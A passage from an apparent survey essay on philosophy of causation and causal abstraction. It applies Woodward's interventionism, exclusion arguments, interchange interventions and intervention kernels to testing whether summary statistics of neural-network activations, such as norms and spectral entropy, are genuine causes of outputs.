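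Also requiring the values to cover all the circumstances that could produce or prevent pecking would favor explanations that Franklin-Hall says suffer from "explanatory hypoxia", because they are so abstract that they hardly tell us what happened. "Red or not red" meets this requirement better than "scarlet or cyan". But the pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum, so a variable that lumps these together with red targets meets it better still. By the same reasoning, an ecologist who explains a shortage of rabbits by a boom in foxes should instead cite a single variable that also covers floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes.

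Preferring *stable* relationships, which hold under many background conditions, doesn't solve the problem either. One can write the conditions into the variable, replacing "red target" with "red target in adequate light" and so on for every other cause of pecking. This makes the relationship perfectly stable but even less informative.

Summary statistics can have the same defect. Let T*(h) be the output that the later layers of a network would compute from the activation h. All activations with the same value of T* lead to the same output by definition, so T* satisfies realization independence in every network. But we learn nothing from this about how any particular network works. A probe trained to predict a model's answer from its activations approximates T*. Even if an experiment showed that the probe's score had a uniform effect on the answer, we might understand the model no better than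 before.

Woodward replied by revising the account. In a comment on Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward explains that proportionality concerns how fully a causal claim represents how the effect depends on its causes. "Scarlet or cyan" leaves out what the pigeon does when it sees crimson or green, so "red or not red" is better. A complete list of shades, with the pigeon's response to each, is just as good as "red or not red" because it leaves nothing out. As the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out, Woodward no longer tries to show that coarse explanations are superior. On the revised account, proportionality allows coarse variables but doesn't require them.

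Woodward thinks that, instead of one giant variable, we should use separate variables for causes that work through distinct pathways and that we can manipulate independently. A blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to red targets but not to tickling, and a single combined variable can't represent this. According to the survey, Woodward has not yet given precise criteria for what counts as one intervention or one pathway. Woodward's answer seems right for the pigeon, whose eyes and chin are plainly separate, but it is harder to apply to a single activation vector, since later units may use all of its entries at once.

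Woodward also observes that nobody can in practice explain pecking from fundamental physics, so our best available explanation will always be a high-level one. This defence of coarse explanations is weaker for neural networks. Researchers can calculate the output exactly from any activation, so they can't justify leaving out detail by saying that a detailed calculation is impossible.

### Properties defined by their effects

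Functionalism poses another challenge. It defines a mental state by its causal role, so pain is a state that injury typically causes and that typically causes wincing and avoidance. Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, argues that properties defined this way fail both of Woodward's conditions for higher-level causes, which are sufficient distinctness from their effects and conditional irrelevance.

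Pain has trouble meeting the distinctness condition because its typical effects are part of what makes a state pain. It has trouble meeting conditional irrelevance because the states that play the role of pain may have little else in common, so they need not affect other things in the same way. Rellihan emphasizes that conditional irrelevance demands far more than multiple realizability. A property is multiply realizable if different states realize it, whereas conditional irrelevance requires that none of the differences between those states matter to the outcome. Rellihan argues that a property could satisfy the bare interventionist criterion and still make no causal contribution of its own.

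Rellihan thinks that this problem affects only functional properties, and that temperature and redness pass Woodward's tests. Norms and entropies, like temperature, are defined without reference to any behaviour, so the objection about distinctness doesn't apply to them. It does apply to a variable defined as "whatever activation pattern makes the model refuse", because that pattern causes refusal by definition.

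### Scattered realizers

In a footnote to *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward doubts that realization independence and distinctness are enough to make a coarse variable a genuine higher-level cause, because a variable might satisfy both conditions even if its realizers were scattered and corresponded to nothing we could measure or manipulate as a unit. Putting a gas in a heat bath affects all its molecules in a coordinated way. Woodward would like to require this kind of coherence in general but does not know how to state the requirement precisely.

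*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses two ways to define a similar idea, which it calls cohesion. One definition requires the realizers of a value to be similar to one another on average. The other requires them to form a connected region, perhaps a convex one, where the straight line between any two realizers contains only other realizers.

For some common summary statistics, the activations that share a value form a convex set, but for others they don't. All activations with the same projection onto a direction lie on a flat surface, so averaging two of them gives another with the same projection. Averaging two activations with the same norm can change the norm. For example, (2, 0) and (−2, 0) both have norm 2, but their average is the zero vector, which has norm 0. Averaging can also change spectral entropy. Consider two 2 × 2 matrices, one with a 1 in the top left corner and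 zeros elsewhere, the other with a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. Each has a spectral entropy of zero, but their average has two equal singular values and an entropy of 0.693, the highest possible for a matrix of that size.

Convexity doesn't reliably indicate causation, though. In the network that computes y = h₁² + h₂², the norm satisfies realization independence and a projection doesn't, even though the projection, unlike the norm, has a convex set of realizers for each value. The survey also reports a dispute about whether the relevant similarities come from fundamental physics, as Michael Strevens holds, or from the higher-level science that uses the variable. For a network, the analogous question is whether two activations are similar when their entries are close together or when they have similar effects on later layers. If similarity depends on those effects, the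 realizers of any value of T* are perfectly similar, and the requirement no longer excludes T*.

The part of Woodward's worry that concerns manipulation looks different in a network. Physiologists can use a voltage clamp to hold the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane at a chosen level without deciding where each ion goes. No comparable device exists for the spectral entropy of an activation matrix. To lower the entropy, an experimenter has to choose a new matrix, and with it a complete set of singular values and directions. Every experiment on spectral entropy therefore tests particular realizers, and the experimenter has to check case by case whether different realizers have the same effect, which a heat bath or a clamp makes easy to observe.

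There is little reason to expect an arbitrary statistic to pass. If f(h) = g(T(h)) and all three functions are smooth, the chain rule gives

∇f(h) = g′(T(h)) ∇T(h).

Wherever the output changes, its direction of fastest change must be parallel to the statistic's. The norm changes fastest along the activation itself, so the output must change when the activation is scaled but not when it is rotated slightly. A projection onto d changes fastest along d, so in a 2,048-dimensional activation the output must not change with small movements in the 2,047 directions orthogonal to d. These requirements apply at every activation, and the definition of a norm or a projection does not ensure that a trained network meets them.

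Rellihan quotes Woodward as accepting that even approximate conditional independence will fail for most arbitrary choices of variables. In some fields, suitable variables may not exist. Woodward cites a model of major depression in men in which the causes include genetic risk, low self-esteem, substance abuse and the early loss of a parent, and none of them screens off the others. If a network's behaviour has causes like these, no single statistic will capture everything about an activation that affects the behaviour, although a longer list of variables might.

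## Whether a coarse variable can be changed on its own

An experimenter can change a summary statistic only by changing the activation it summarizes. To raise a norm from 1 to 2, the experimenter has to write a different vector into the network, and later layers compute their output from that vector. Some philosophers argue that this kind of dependence leaves a macro-variable, such as a norm, with no effects at all. If they are right, no experiment on a norm or an entropy could validate a causal explanation, even if all activations with the same value of the statistic had the same effect.

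The worry comes from the philosophy of mind. In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) presents it as four claims that cannot all be true: (1) mental properties are distinct from physical ones, though physical properties necessitate them; (2) every event has a complete physical explanation; (3) some events have mental explanations; and (4) if one set of properties completely explains an event, no other properties explain it. The same conflict arises for summary statistics, because a network's weights and activations already account for every output.

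The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used reasoning of this kind to argue that mental properties, if they are distinct from physical ones, cause nothing. His argument assumes that physical events have sufficient physical causes, and that effects do not systematically have two sufficient causes. Many philosophers hoped that interventionism would avoid this conclusion, because changing people's mental states seems to change what their bodies do.

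### The exclusion argument

Baumgartner (2009), in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argued that interventionism makes the problem worse. The argument uses the definitions in Woodward's 2003 book and applies to any macro-variable X, any realizer of it and any later outcome Y:

1. X causes Y only if an intervention on X is possible that would change Y.
2. An intervention on X must affect Y only through X, and it must be independent of every cause of Y that acts by another route.
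3. X is not identical to its realizer, neither of them causes the other, and X cannot change unless the realizer changes.
4. The realizer causes Y.

By premises 3 and 4, the realizer has a route to Y that does not pass through X. Anything that changes X also changes the realizer, which violates premise 2. So nobody can intervene on X, and by premise 1, X does not cause Y. Woodward's definition also requires the experimenter to hold fixed all variables that are not on the path from X to Y, which is impossible when one of them is the realizer.

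This argument assumes less than Kim's, because the realizer only has to be *a* cause of Y, not a sufficient one. Baumgartner also doesn't assume that effects rarely have two sufficient causes. Suppose one neuron makes two others fire, and either of those is enough to fire a fourth. An experimenter can silence one of the middle neurons and switch the other on and off, so each can pass Woodward's test. A macro-variable fails the test because nobody can change it while its realizer stays the same.

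This conclusion is hard to accept because it implies that the temperature of a gas has no effect on its pressure, and that the norm has no effect in a network that computes y = h₁² + h₂², where the norm determines the output. The argument applies equally to this network and to one that ignores the norm, so it cannot help anyone choose between statistics.

### Woodward's reply

In the earlier of his two answers, from 2008, Woodward said that a causal claim is ill-defined if it requires interventions that are impossible for logical or conceptual reasons. Baumgartner points out that this blocks the argument but does not help people who want to say that mental states cause actions, because it makes their claim meaningless instead of false.

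The later answer changes the definition of an intervention. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward argues that exclusion arguments make mistaken assumptions about what an experimenter should hold fixed. Baumgartner reconstructs the revised definition in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (2013). An intervention on X may affect Y through X or through a variable on which X depends by definition or by supervenience, the relation in which one property cannot change unless another does. The intervention must still be independent of every other cause of Y. When testing whether X causes Y, the experimenter holds ordinary confounders fixed but not the variables that realize X.

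Nobody can change total cholesterol while holding both HDL and LDL fixed, but this doesn't mean that the total has no effect on the heart. Similarly, researchers who test a pill do not try to give it to patients while holding its chemistry fixed. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward, 2022) gives a general rule that an intervention on an upper-level variable simultaneously changes its realizer in a way consistent with the new value, and that the realizer is not a confounder.

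Baumgartner shows that a simpler repair, leaving the realizer off the list of variables and requiring interventions to be independent only of the listed causes, does not work. A confounder would stop counting whenever someone failed to list it. For example, a researcher could establish that the norm causes the output y = h₁ by leaving h₁ off the list.

Woodward has a separate test for whether two variables are distinct enough for one to cause the other. Variables are *independently fixable* if each can be set to any of its values in combination with any values of the others. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and the conductance of its ion channels pass this test, even though the channels are part of the membrane. Woodward notes that experimenters can alter the channels by molecular means while clamping the voltage. An activation and its norm fail, because setting the activation to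 (0.6, 0.8) also sets its norm to 1. But the norm at one layer and a unit at the next layer pass, because an experimenter can overwrite both. So a coarse variable can often be changed independently of its effects, which is what a causal claim needs, though never independently of its realizer.

### An idle variable that no test could expose

Baumgartner accepts that the revised definition allows macro-variables to be causes, but objects that it does so too easily. For example, two causal diagrams could relate a decision, the brain state that realizes it, and a later signal to the muscles. In one, both the decision and the brain state have arrows to the signal. In the other, only the brain state does, so the decision does not cause the signal. The diagrams' predictions differ only for an experiment that changes the decision while holding the brain state fixed. That experiment is impossible,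 so no evidence from interventions could favour either diagram.

Yet the revised definition always selects the diagram with the extra arrow. Baumgartner argues that if this choice is a claim about the world, it assumes without argument that idle macro-variables never exist. If it is only a convention for drawing diagrams, it is harmless, but a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible would be just as good and would make every macro-variable idle. Woodward responds that the question of which diagram is true is ill-posed, because a causal difference requires a difference in what manipulations would do.

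Baumgartner seems right that experiments cannot show that mental states have causal powers beyond those of the brain. But this point has very little bearing on summary statistics. Baumgartner concedes that total cholesterol is just the sum of its parts, and that claims about the total and claims about the parts describe the same physiological mechanism in more or less detail. A norm is likewise a formula applied to the entries of a vector, and nobody supposes that it affects the next layer in addition to the effects of those entries.

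Baumgartner adds that HDL and LDL therefore cannot confound a test of total cholesterol, so researchers need not hold either fixed. This is true of confounding in the usual sense, but it could mislead, because a researcher who ignores HDL and LDL will not discover that total cholesterol has no single effect.

Experiments can resolve the ambiguity that should worry researchers. Suppose a second network computes y = 0.6‖h‖, while the two-unit network computes y = h₁. Rescaling the vector (0.6, 0.8) without rotating it produces the same output from both networks at every norm, such as 1.2 at norm 2. Rotating the vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0) keeps its norm at 1 but changes the two-unit network's output from 0.6 to 1, while the second network's output stays at 0.6.

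### The same dispute in causal graphs

Alexander Gebharter, another critic of interventionist replies to Kim, restated the exclusion argument with causal Bayesian networks, which combine a diagram of arrows with a probability distribution. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, set out the two rules his version uses. The causal Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of everything that is not one of its effects, once its direct causes are known. The minimality condition removes any arrow not needed to satisfy the first rule. Once the brain state is known, the mental state adds no information about what happens next, because the brain state determines the mental state. The minimality condition therefore removes the arrow from the mental state to the action. This version does not require the assumption that physical causes are complete.

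Stern and Eva defend interventionism with the same tools. They extend the diagrams so that an arrow can stand for either causation or supervenience. The two relations produce similar patterns in data. For instance, a surface's colour and its electrical conductivity may be correlated, but they become independent once we specify the subatomic structure on which both depend. They then argue that Gebharter's conclusion depends on two contentious hidden premises, one about which variables may appear together in a diagram and one about what the diagrams imply for causal relevance. On the interventionist view that Weslake describes, X causes Y if at least one suitable diagram represents it as a cause, even if other diagrams containing both variables do not.

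Researchers still cannot pick whichever diagram they like, because the standard theory requires a diagram to include every common cause of its variables. Without this rule, someone who left out the weather could infer that suntan lotion sales cause ice cream sales, or the reverse.

For a network, the deleted arrow is a consequence of arithmetic. Since h determines T(h),

P(y | h, T(h)) = P(y | h)

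for every statistic T. In a diagram that contains the whole activation, the norm therefore loses its arrow in the network y = h₁² + h₂² just as it does in the network y = h₁. If the diagram contains only the norm and the output, an experiment that rescales the vector supports an arrow in both networks. Stern and Eva's defence removes a reason to think that statistics can never be causes, but neither diagram shows which statistics are. That takes a test of conditional irrelevance, which fixes the norm and varies the activation.

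### Fat-handed interventions

Woodward calls an intervention *fat-handed* if it changes the target variable and also other variables that affect the outcome by a different route. Romero's *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms* (2015) uses this idea to interpret experiments in biology. For example, damaging a certain brain region impairs face recognition, and showing people faces activates that region, so it can look as if the part and the whole cause each other's behaviour.

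According to Romero, both measurements describe a single physical event at different resolutions, so any intervention on one is also an intervention on the other. Pushing a tyre makes it roll and makes its rubber molecules move, but the rolling does not cause the molecules to move. Similarly, an edit that raises h₁ also raises the norm, but the rise in h₁ does not cause the rise in the norm. Romero denies only that a whole and its parts cause each other's behaviour. Coarse variables can still cause other coarse variables, so this is no reason to deny that a norm at one layer affects a later output.

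Romero also compares two kinds of fat-handedness. Chemotherapy kills healthy cells along with cancer cells, though a more precise drug might spare the healthy ones. Rolling a tyre always moves its rubber, however precise the instrument. The two cases have the same structure for Romero's purposes, because one action changes two variables in each, but the difference between them is crucial for someone testing a summary statistic.

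*Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* observes that fat-handed interventions leave it underdetermined which parts belong to a mechanism, and adds the requirement that an intervention be "horizontally surgical", meaning surgical relative to every level. Doubling the vector (0.6, 0.8) does not seem to qualify, because it changes both units. Raising only h₁ or only h₂ would qualify, since each edit changes a single unit and, with it, the norm. Raising h₂ until the norm is 2 leaves the output y = h₁ at 0.6, while raising h₁ to reach the same norm gives an output of about 1.83. Horizontal surgicality is therefore not enough to give the norm one definite effect on the output.

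### Realizers and side effects

Doubling (0.6, 0.8) raises the norm from 1 to 2 and h₁ from 0.6 to 1.2. The norm cannot rise unless some entry changes, so a change in the activation is not in itself an objection to the experiment. But h₁ did not have to change, since the activation (0.6, 1.91) also has norm 2. The rise in h₁ is a *side effect*, a change in a property that the target statistic does not fix. It is also a rival explanation of the result, and the correct one in this network.

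We can classify a change by asking whether it would occur in every activation with the target value. Every activation with norm 2 has squared entries that add up to 4, and if there are only two entries, at least one must have an absolute value of at least 1.41. An experimenter who sets the norm to 2 cannot avoid these properties, so they are not a flaw in the experiment. An h₁ of 1.2 is avoidable, because other activations with norm 2 have different values of h₁.

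Woodward's revised definition does not make this distinction by itself. It exempts routes through any variable on which the norm depends by definition, including h₁. Doubling the activation vector therefore counts as a legitimate intervention on the norm, and the norm counts as a cause of y = h₁. The exemption becomes absurd if we treat the whole activation as the realizer of every statistic computed from it. For example, doubling the vector raises the idle unit h₂ from 0.8 to 1.6 and also raises the output, so h₂ would count as a cause of an output that does not depend on it. We can avoid this result for h₂ because its value depends on only one entry, which makes the change in h₁ an ordinary confounder. That argument does not apply to the norm, which depends on both entries.

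Woodward's additional requirement of realization independence rules out the norm. Without realization independence, the exclusion worry returns in a milder form. Rellihan observes in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* that a higher-level property that fails conditional irrelevance is in much the same position as the exclusion argument would have put it.

In medicine, a side effect often works through something outside the variable under study, as when exercise strengthens the heart as well as reducing weight. An edit to an activation usually has its side effects inside the vector that the statistic summarizes. Dong adopts Woodward's exemption for routes through a realizer, under which the experimenter need not hold the entire activation fixed but should not ignore everything else that changes in the vector. Holding a particular feature of the activation fixed is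 still possible and often informative.

Any edit that raises the norm has some side effect, because the experimenter must choose one vector out of many. In the two-unit network, h₁ or h₂ has to change, but either one can stay fixed. A side effect misleads only if the outcome depends on it. When y = h₁² + h₂², doubling the vector also doubles h₁, but this doesn't mislead because every activation with norm 2 gives an output of 4. Finding a side effect therefore does not refute a claim about a statistic, but it gives the experimenter a specific alternative to test with another edit that reaches the same value without that side effect.

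Plattner and colleagues' repair for broken 3D surfaces lowered the spectral entropy, but it also suppressed the harmful directions, and that suppression explained why the repair worked. Lowering the entropy requires changing the matrix somehow, but it does not require suppressing those directions.

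## Causal abstraction and averages over realizers

Woodward's condition has a formal counterpart in *causal abstraction*, a theory that compares a detailed and a coarse causal model of the same system. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if it correctly predicts the results of interventions on the detailed model. Researchers can use the theory to measure how badly a summary statistic fails and to define what it means to "set" a statistic whose realizers have different effects.

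A *structural causal model* gives an equation for each variable in a system, which computes it from other variables. The starting values come from background variables, whose values are set outside the model. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and leave the others unchanged. A neural network already has this form, with one equation per unit and the input as background. In the two-unit network, the last equation is y = h₁. Setting the activation to (1.2, 1.6) replaces the equations for h₁ and h₂ with the constants 1.2 and 1.6, so y = 1.2.

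### Two routes to one answer

Let L be a detailed model and H a coarse one. A function τ turns each state of L into a state of H, and a rule ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed calling H an *exact transformation* of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes this as two procedures that must give the same result. In the first, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and summarize the outcome. In the second, we summarize the intervention and apply it to the coarse model. If chance plays a part, both procedures must give the same probability distribution.

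For a network that computes y = h₁² + h₂², the coarse model y = ‖h‖² satisfies the condition, because every activation with norm 2 gives an output of 4. For a network that computes y = h₁, the activations (1.2, 1.6) and (0, 2) both have norm 2 but give outputs of 1.2 and 0. A coarse model that contains only the norm predicts the same output for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. The condition therefore amounts to realization independence plus a correct equation in the coarse model.

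Beckers and Halpern repeat a case from Rubenstein and colleagues in which an average is a valid causal variable. One layer of variables feeds another through linear equations, and every variable in the first layer has the same total effect on the second. For example, x₁ might pass 0.7 of its value to y₁ and 0.3 to y₂, while x₂ passes 0.2 and 0.8. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) then produce (1.4, 0.6) and (0.4, 1.6). The individual outputs differ, but both pairs add up to 2, so the sum of the inputs is a good causal variable for the sum of the outputs but not for y₁.

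Whether a coarse model is a valid abstraction depends heavily on which interventions are allowed. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The coarse model keeps only each group's total vote and the winner. This model works because interventions are allowed only on the advertisements. If someone could fix voter 3's vote, it would be unclear which intervention on a group total this corresponds to.

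We can use the same device to make the norm pass in the network y = h₁. If the only allowed interventions rescale the vector (0.6, 0.8), the coarse model y = 0.6‖h‖ is always correct. Beckers and Halpern think Rubenstein's definition is too permissive, because a convenient choice of ω or of probabilities can hide important differences between two models. In their stricter versions, τ determines ω. The norm fails the strictest of these, which cover every intervention that τ can translate, whether or not the modeller listed it.

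They expect *constructive abstraction* to be the most useful version in practice. Each coarse variable has its own group of detailed variables, the groups do not overlap, and some detailed variables may belong to no group. A statistic of one layer fits this pattern, with the layer's units as one group and the output units as another. Two statistics of the same activation, such as its norm and a projection, do not fit, because both depend on the same units.

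Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the larger. Its hidden units are y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂ − x₁, each replaced by zero if negative, and y₃ = x₁ + x₂. The output is half the sum of the three. They first remove y₃, so that the output depends directly on the inputs, then merge y₁ and y₂ into one variable, and finally reduce that variable to a binary one that records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The resulting coarse model outputs x₁ if it is and x₂ otherwise.

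They present this coarse model as an abstraction of the network, and it gives the right output for every input. But it fails under interventions on the merged variable. With inputs 3 and 1, the merged variable is (2, 0) and the output is 3. Replacing (2, 0) with (5, 0), its value for inputs 10 and 5, changes the network's output to (5 + 0 + 3 + 1)/2 = 4.5. The coarse model still predicts 3, because the answer to the question is still "yes". Both (2, 0) and (5, 0) are realizers of "yes", but the network's output depends on which one is used.

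### Interchange interventions

That last replacement was an *interchange intervention*. Geiger and colleagues base their account of how to interpret networks on this kind of patching. The experimenter runs the network on a "base" input, but sets some of its units to the values they have on a different, "source" input. The experimenter then makes the matching swap in the coarse model and compares the two outputs.

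Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, which record whether each pair matches. The researchers design a small network by hand in which four units of the first hidden layer receive the first pair and the other four receive the second. Suppose the base input is two squares and two triangles, so the answer is True, and the first pair of the source input is a square and a pentagon. If the first four units are given their values from the source input, the algorithm predicts False, because only one pair now matches. The network passes this trial if it also answers False. A source pair of a square and a triangle would produce different activations in those four units, but the algorithm predicts the same effect.

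*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the coarse model give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score is the ordinary rate of agreement between the network and the model. The test is harder when the inputs differ. For example, the model of the larger number agrees with its network on every input but fails many swaps.

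The score is an average, so it depends on which swaps the experimenter tries and how often. Suppose 90% of inputs to the network y = h₁ produce activations along (0.6, 0.8) and the rest produce activations along (−0.6, 0.8). If we swap in the whole activation, the network gives the output it would have given for the source input. The coarse model y = 0.6‖h‖ is right whenever the source belongs to the larger group, so it scores 90%. In this network, the test measures only how well the norm predicts the output on ordinary inputs. If all inputs belonged to the larger group, the norm would score 100%, even though rotating the activation slightly would change the output.

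This limitation comes partly from how Geiger and colleagues construct the translation from activations to coarse values. They use what the network does on each input, so an activation that no input produces has no coarse value. A norm or an entropy has a formula that covers every activation, so researchers can test it on realizers that interchange interventions don't reach, if they think those realizers are relevant.

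Many candidate variables are spread over all the units of a layer, so swapping a few units would not isolate them. Geiger and colleagues instead change coordinates, swap one of the new coordinates and change back. For a projection, the change of coordinates can be a simple rotation. For a norm, the result depends on the other coordinates. For example, the original vector might be (0.6, 0.8) and the source's norm 2. If the coordinates are the norm and the angle, the swap rescales the vector and the output is 1.2. If they are the norm and one of the units, the swap keeps that unit fixed and the output is about 1.83 or 0.6, depending on the unit. Choosing the other coordinates therefore also chooses a realizer, even if the experimenter does not think of it that way.

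### Intervention kernels

Most statistics will fail the exact condition, and researchers may still want to know what happens when they set one. An *intervention kernel* q(h | s) is the probability that a procedure uses the activation h when it sets the statistic to s. The effect of setting the statistic is then the average of the effects of setting the activation, with q as the weights:

P(y | do(s)) = Σ q(h | s) P(y | do(h)),

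where the sum runs over the realizers of s, and becomes an integral if there is a continuum of them.

In the two-unit network, the activations (1.2, 1.6), (0, 2) and (−1.2, 1.6) all have norm 2 but give outputs of 1.2, 0 and −1.2. The average output after setting the norm to 2 therefore depends on how the kernel weights these activations. A kernel that always rescales the starting vector (0.6, 0.8) puts all its weight on the first, which gives 1.2. Equal weights give (1.2 + 0 − 1.2)/3 = 0. If ordinary inputs with norm 2 produced the first activation 80% of the time and the others 10% each, a kernel with those weights would give 0.84.

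### Where the weights come from

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) first considers the worst-case error, which is the largest gap between the coarse model's prediction and the detailed model's result over all allowed interventions. At norm 2, the output of the two-unit network can be anything from −2 to 2, so the best single prediction is 0, which can be wrong by as much as 2.

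They point out that the worst case is often too strict. A room with one very hot corner and ice everywhere else could average 70°F, but people who set a thermostat to 70°F don't worry about this because a heater with a fan spreads the warmth fairly evenly. The modeller can therefore specify an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability that each detailed intervention carried out a given coarse intervention. Every allowed realizer must get some weight, so an experimenter who only rescales activations has to declare that rescalings are the only allowed realizers. The modeller also has to choose a measure of distance between outcomes.

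Rischel and Weichwald (2021) use a similar object, which they call an "intervention kernel", in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*. They prefer a kernel to a list of allowed interventions because a list can't record that some realizers are more likely than others. The modeller specifies the kernel but doesn't need to choose a distance between outcomes. Instead, the error measures how much a single observation would reveal about whether it came from the coarse model or the detailed one.

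When someone simplifies a model in stages, for example from an activation to ten projections and then to one number, the total error on this measure is never more than the sum of the errors of the stages. Other measures, such as the commonly used KL divergence, lack this property. In Rischel and Weichwald's example of a room with two air conditioners, the KL divergence gives errors of 0.22 and 0.39 for two successive simplifications but 1.52 for both together. Their own measure gives 0.20 and 0.22 for the same simplifications and 0.37 for both together.

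The two approaches can assign very different errors to the same statistic. Suppose the three activations with norm 2 have equal weights. Beckers and colleagues compare the coarse prediction with each realizer's output separately, then average the gaps. A prediction of 0 is wrong by 1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the error is 0.8. Rischel and Weichwald average over realizers first, then compare. A coarse model in which norm 2 gives 1.2, 0 or −1.2 with equal probability matches that average exactly, so its error for this intervention is zero. They expect a large error when realizers have very different effects, which is right for coarse models that predict a single output. However, a coarse model with random outputs can treat those differences as noise. The method of Beckers and colleagues seems the better guide to whether the norm explains the output, because its error stays large as long as the realizers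 produce very different outputs.

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, search for a good coarse variable instead of testing one already chosen. Their method compresses a set of variables as far as possible while keeping a chosen amount of causal control over an outcome. One of their examples is a mouse gene with four sites that may carry mutations. Wild strains have different mutations from laboratory strains and also weigh less, so a purely statistical summary of the gene might track the strain instead of the mutations' effects.

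To compute how much control a candidate variable has, they need to know the effect of setting it. The experimenter assigns a prior probability to every detailed state, and Bayes' rule turns these priors into an *intervention decoder*, their name for the kernel. In practice they use a uniform prior, which gives every realizer the same weight when the statistic has a fixed formula. The effect for the three listed activations is therefore again 0.

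Equal weights are well defined for the discrete variables that Simoes and colleagues consider, but activations are continuous, so what counts as a uniform distribution depends on which quantity we measure. Suppose a network outputs the absolute value of h₁. If we choose activations of norm 2 so that every angle is equally likely, the average output is 4/π, or about 1.27. If we instead make every value of h₁ from −2 to 2 equally likely, the average is 1.

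The fourth proposal takes its weights from the system itself. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call a rule much like realization independence the *abstract invariance condition*. They think researchers who reduce the dimension of their data usually can't verify this condition and often violate it, so they weight each realizer by its natural probability, given the coarse value and the variables that cause it.

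Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 3 lead to approval of a claim with probability 0.9, and plan 2 with probability 0.1. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, so a coarse model might record only "cheap" or "expensive". The first company sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, and the second company does the reverse. Assigning a cheap plan to a customer of the first company therefore gives an approval rate of

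0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and for a customer of the second company it gives 0.26. If each company has half the customers, the overall rate is 0.5, which is not the rate for any plan or for either company.

In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model, it also affects approval when the plan's category stays the same, because the company carries information about which cheap plan the customer has. Xia and Bareinboim show that the coarse causal diagram needs an extra arrow from the company to the approval. Similarly, if French and English prompts to a network produce activations with the same norm but different directions, the language should seem to influence the output by a route that bypasses the norm, even if all of its influence passes through that one activation.

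Their proposal leaves the experimenter less freedom in choosing weights, but it requires knowing what causes the variable and how often each realizer occurs. In a network, however, the complete input determines the activation, so once we fix the input there is nothing left to average over. The experimenter therefore has to describe inputs coarsely, perhaps by language or topic, and that description will affect the answer.

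### Confounding that comes from the summary

The choice of realizers can also make a causal relation look confounded when it isn't. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) describes two identical shops that each sell two products at different prices. The owners want to know how total revenue depends on the total number of items sold. If the products cost $10 and $30, and their sales vary independently and by the same amount, then each extra item in the sales records goes with $20 of extra revenue on average.

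The first owner sets the total by reproducing the mix of products that usually goes with it, and finds that an extra item brings in $20. The second owner lets sales of the cheap product run as usual, advertises the expensive one until the total reaches its target, and finds that an extra item brings in $30. The gap between the records and the second owner's experiment comes entirely from how that owner changed the total. Such a gap is usually a sign of a confounder, a third factor that affects both variables, but there is none here, and the two shops have the same customers and prices.

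The experiment can also agree with the records when there is a confounder. Suppose a promotion leads customers to buy one item at a discount and another at full price. Promotions then increase both full-price sales and revenue, so they are a confounder. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the full prices differ enough from one another, the owner can still choose a mix of products for which the experiment agrees with the records.

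Researchers who study networks often compare a correlation with the result of an intervention. Suppose an output rises by 0.6 per unit of norm on ordinary inputs but by 0.9 per unit when they edit the norm. Before looking for a hidden common cause, they should check whether the edit produced the same kinds of activation as the ordinary inputs.

Zhu and colleagues recommend the *natural micro-realization*, which draws the detailed state from those that ordinarily occur with the chosen total, as in VanderWeele and Hernan's hypothetical trial. If nothing confounds the detailed variables, such an experiment always agrees with the observational data, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the detailed equations. Zhu and colleagues see this as an advantage over the weights of Beckers and colleagues, since people are unlikely to agree on weights for a huge number of possible interventions. The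 drawback, as with any average over existing versions, is that the result changes if customers' habits change.

The guarantee applies to networks only if the edited activation carries all of the input's influence on the output. In a language model, the prompt also affects the answer through other positions, so patching in natural activations at a single position may not reproduce the correlation.

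Zhu and colleagues note that equilibrium thermodynamics avoids the problem. The distribution over a gas's molecular states is the same whether someone set the pressure or only observed it. Physicists can therefore say that a change in pressure has a single effect, without describing the apparatus. Edited activations are not guaranteed to resemble ordinary ones in this way.

### Doubts about any consistency condition

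Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, suspect that for most everyday causal claims, no consistency condition, however weak, will hold. They believe the effects of the coarse variables in these claims depend too heavily on how someone changes them. For instance, a city can reduce traffic on a road by lowering the speed limit, which sends drivers onto other roads, or by running more buses, which doesn't.

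Janzing and Garrido Mejia do not try to prove this, but they show that the direction of causation, as well as the size of an effect, can depend on which actions are available. In their example, X₁ determines Y₁, and Y₂ determines X₂. The coarse variables are the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ will find that raising the X average raises the Y average, but raising the Y average does not change the X average. Someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will find that the Y average affects the X average and not the other way around.

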